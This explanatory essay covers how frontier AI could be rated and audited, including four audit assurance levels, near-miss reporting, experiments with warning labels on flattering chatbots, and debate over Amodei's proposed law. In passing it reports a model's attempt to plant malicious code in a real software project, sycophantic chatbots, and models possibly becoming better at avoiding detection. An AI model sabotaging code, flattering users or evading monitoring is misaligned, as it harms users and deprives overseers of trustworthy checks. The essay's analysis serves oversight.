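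Euro NCAP gave carmakers a reason to protect pedestrians by counting pedestrian protection towards a car's overall star rating. An AI rating scheme could similarly withhold its top grade from any company with weak safeguards against misuse or poor protection against theft of its models. But safeguards against biological misuse block some customers' legitimate requests, whereas a softer car front barely inconveniences the driver. A company might therefore give up the top grade if too few buyers cared about it.

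Updates are a bigger problem for AI than for cars. A car with five stars has the same door frame years later, but an AI company can change a model's instructions, filters or tools overnight. Suppose a company makes ten changes a month, and each has a 2% chance of invalidating the rating. After three months, the chance that the rating no longer holds is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

Brundage and colleagues propose basing the frequency of checks on how quickly things change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and software would monitor continuously for smaller changes. If a key assumption behind a finding stopped being true, the finding would expire automatically. TRUSTe's seal shows the need for automatic expiry, because it stayed on websites whose yearly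 reviews TRUSTe had allegedly skipped.

### Four levels of audit

In the same January 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a company's safety and security claims, using non-public information. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

They want auditors to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. For example, a company may protect its public chatbot well but use a less restricted version internally, or leave its stored models exposed to theft.

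Audits can go into more or less depth, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are very rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems, and practices that differ from the documents |
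| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of logs, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of cheating |

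Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's access since October 2026 goes well beyond AAL-1, although Anthropic can still redact some of METR's findings.

The requirements for independence also rise with the level. At AAL-1, auditors would disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they would also have to spread their income across clients and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. From AAL-3 upwards, somebody other than the AI company would have to pay. The audits that are possible today fall below that level, so AI companies could still pay their own auditors, the system that worked so badly in Gujarat. The proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay, and cites Enron, the American energy company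 that collapsed in an accounting scandal, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

The proposal's many authors include employees of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, and Trout and a colleague from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These authors know the work well, but they also have an interest in persuading AI companies and governments to buy more of it.

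### Whether audits would help careful companies

Brundage and colleagues argue that without audits, careful developers bear the cost of safety while "less cautious actors can make similar claims at lower expense". This is Akerlof's problem. They don't measure how badly it affects AI companies, but their argument is plausible, since any company can write that it takes safety seriously.

Suppose a careful company spends $50 million on safety and a careless one spends $5 million. If both publish the same reassuring claims and buyers pay them the same, the careless company is $45 million better off. A $1 million audit that only the careful company could pass would let buyers tell them apart, but the careful company would still come out behind unless passing brought in at least $46 million. Even with the audit, buyers may not be willing to pay that much more for safety, especially when it protects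 other people.

If audits are voluntary, a careful company may be the only one to pay for an audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this risk and want nearly every frontier company to take part. Large customers and governments could encourage that by refusing to buy from companies that haven't been audited.

### What auditors cannot yet establish

The proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026. It said that auditors might manage AAL-3 by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 with enough early investment. At the two lower levels, auditors have to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they can catch carelessness and some false claims but cannot rule out a hidden training run.

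Even with complete access, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed the best known methods for making a model behave well and still not know whether those methods worked. The proposal lists unknown weaknesses in these methods among the things an AAL-3 audit could miss. Crash testers don't have this problem because the physics of collisions is well understood.

An audit can also find no sign of danger without showing that there is none. In the proposal's example of an AAL-1 conclusion, auditors test a system for three weeks and find no evidence that it can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. A buyer could easily take this to mean that the system can't assist with them, but a skilled attacker might get it to do so given three months.

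### Checking scores against disasters

Researchers can check crash ratings because crashes are common. Duong and Scott had records of 942 deaths from one American state. Some AI harms, such as wrong advice and data leaks, may also be frequent enough for this kind of check, if companies or their customers share the records. Catastrophes, which ratings are meant to keep rare, are too infrequent for it.

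Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful company will get through ten years without one about 90% of the time, and the careless company about 82% of the time. A buyer who began by thinking a company equally likely to be either kind would, after ten clean years, put the chance that it was careful at

0.904/(0.904 + 0.817) ≈ 53%.

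A buyer would therefore have learned almost nothing from ten years of good behaviour. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1%, researchers would need about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, such as 25 years of records from 12 companies. By then the companies would have replaced their models dozens of times, so the early records would be weak evidence about the current models.

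Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, are more frequent. One example is Claude Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. Brundage and colleagues point out that near misses in aviation often give early warning of later failures, and that people report near misses honestly only if the reporting system is independent and protects them from retaliation.

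If companies reported near misses in a standard way, researchers could test whether models with better safety ratings had fewer near misses. A rating that didn't predict near misses would be less credible as a predictor of more serious failures. Standard reports would also let engineers learn from other companies' mistakes and let testers turn each new kind of failure into a test.

But the number of near misses a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. Suppose a careful company has 20 near misses in a year and detects 18, while a careless one has 60 and detects 12. Buyers who compare the reports will prefer the careless company. Publishing a ranking based on these counts would also penalize companies for monitoring their models well. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could reduce this problem by monitoring every company in the same way and counting the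 near misses themselves.

We also cannot use near misses to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody knows what share of them would turn into one. It might be one in 100 or one in a million, and it could change as models become more capable. Some catastrophes may come without a warning that people recognise. For example, somebody planning a biological attack might ask a series of harmless-looking questions. A fall in recorded near misses is encouraging, but it could also mean that models have become better at avoiding detection.

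### What people do with labels

An accurate rating is useful only if it changes what buyers do. Erlei and colleagues ran an experiment in which people could hand decisions to AI systems of mixed quality. Bad systems were rare, fairly common or very common. At each level, some participants saw no information about individual systems and others saw only each system's accuracy. One more group, for whom bad systems were very common, saw both each system's accuracy and the quality of its data.

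The accuracy label did not lead people to use AI more often, but it improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. The group with full information also avoided the bad systems, but let AI make only about 58% of its decisions, even though the systems it chose were right 90% of the time. Because they made the remaining decisions themselves, these participants earned about 20% less than they could have.

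In the market with few bad systems, people who saw only the accuracy label did as well as people with full information did in the worst market. This suggests that removing bad products can help buyers as much as giving them full information. It also supports a short rating that people can act on, with details available to those who want them. But the participants were the ones who lost out when they chose badly, so the experiment does not show whether they would use a label about harm to others.

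Warnings were less successful in the experiment reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The analysis covered 2,610 of the 2,800 people recruited. Each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, a second saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, and a third saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The fourth group's warning added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

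The plain AI label, the kind that recent legislative proposals have focused on, made no detectable difference. Both warnings about flattery made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. These effects were small, between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably make people less convinced they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels could give a "false sense of protection".

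The contrast is a little less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The first two estimates could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.2. The estimated effects on willingness to repair the relationship were closer to zero, one positive and one negative.

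Participants also could not switch to another chatbot. A label that compared products might work by helping people choose a less flattering one, just as a crash rating helps people choose a safer car but does little to protect them in an unsafe one. The drop in willingness to return somewhat supports this idea, but the experiment did not test whether people would switch.

### Voluntary ratings or law

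AI companies also influence each other without ratings or laws. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some recruits may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic. Recruits give up nothing by naming one, so by Spence's reasoning it is a weak signal.

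Amodei does not think this kind of influence is enough. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his argument that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk even if all the others were safe. A voluntary rating does least to restrain such a company, because it can decline to take part, as many makers of unhealthy food declined to display Australia's health stars.

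In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei therefore proposed a law with five main elements. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a release or a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. The law would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI, and moderate the industry's pace of progress.

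*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes one way to set the speed limit, which would be to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days. The difference illustrates Amodei's case for a law, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals.

Compulsory testing still needs penalties. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR's work at Anthropic and the supervision of banks, because bank supervisors are backed by government penalties. This is a fair criticism of the voluntary arrangement. The November proposal partly answers it by letting the government block models, but a regulator would also have to be willing to use that power. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues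 cite, came after a regulator with strong legal powers left too much of the checking to the manufacturer.

### Whether the rules would protect large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry's leaders would shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that he argues large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

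The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules apply to everyone. A $600,000 audit would take 12% of the revenue of a company earning $5 million a year, but only 0.12% for one earning $500 million. But a law can exempt small companies. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, as described in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants FAA-style testing for frontier AI releases*, would require testing for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and also for models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also exclude businesses that only adapt somebody else's model without making it much more capable.

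Exemptions also have drawbacks. Safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter. A threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it, as Chilean cereal makers did with sugar. And a highly capable model is no less dangerous to the public because a small company built it. Companies could contribute to a common fund in proportion to their revenue, which could pay for small companies' audits and remove much of their disadvantage.

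Large companies could also benefit by helping to write the tests, as food companies did with Smart Choices. If Anthropic would gain from a rule, that is a good reason to let somebody else set the pass mark, though it does not mean the rule is bad.

### Weak standards and false reassurance

A law that names a particular test could keep it in use long after companies have learned to pass it. NHTSA's star ratings have had no major upgrade since the 2011 models, and AI changes much faster than cars. Lawmakers could instead require testing and leave the choice of tests to a specialist body. Brundage and colleagues propose an organisation to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the one that supervises American accounting firms. The government would approve its standards. Such a body could update its tests faster than a legislature, but the companies it dealt with every day would have many chances to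 argue for easier ones.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He adds, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, that people should still be able to sue a company that obeys the law if its carelessness causes harm. The company would then have a reason to fix a known danger even if the official test missed it.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. Many people think a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, although auditors promise much less. An AI rating could state its date, the depth of the audit and the dangers it did not cover, but the experiment with flattery warnings gives little reason to expect such notes to protect people who keep using the product. Withholding the rating when the evidence is thin would be safer, though buyers would have less information.

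VandeHei and Allen found that, as of early December 2026, the calls for regulation since September had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. The leading labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but Stanton quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.
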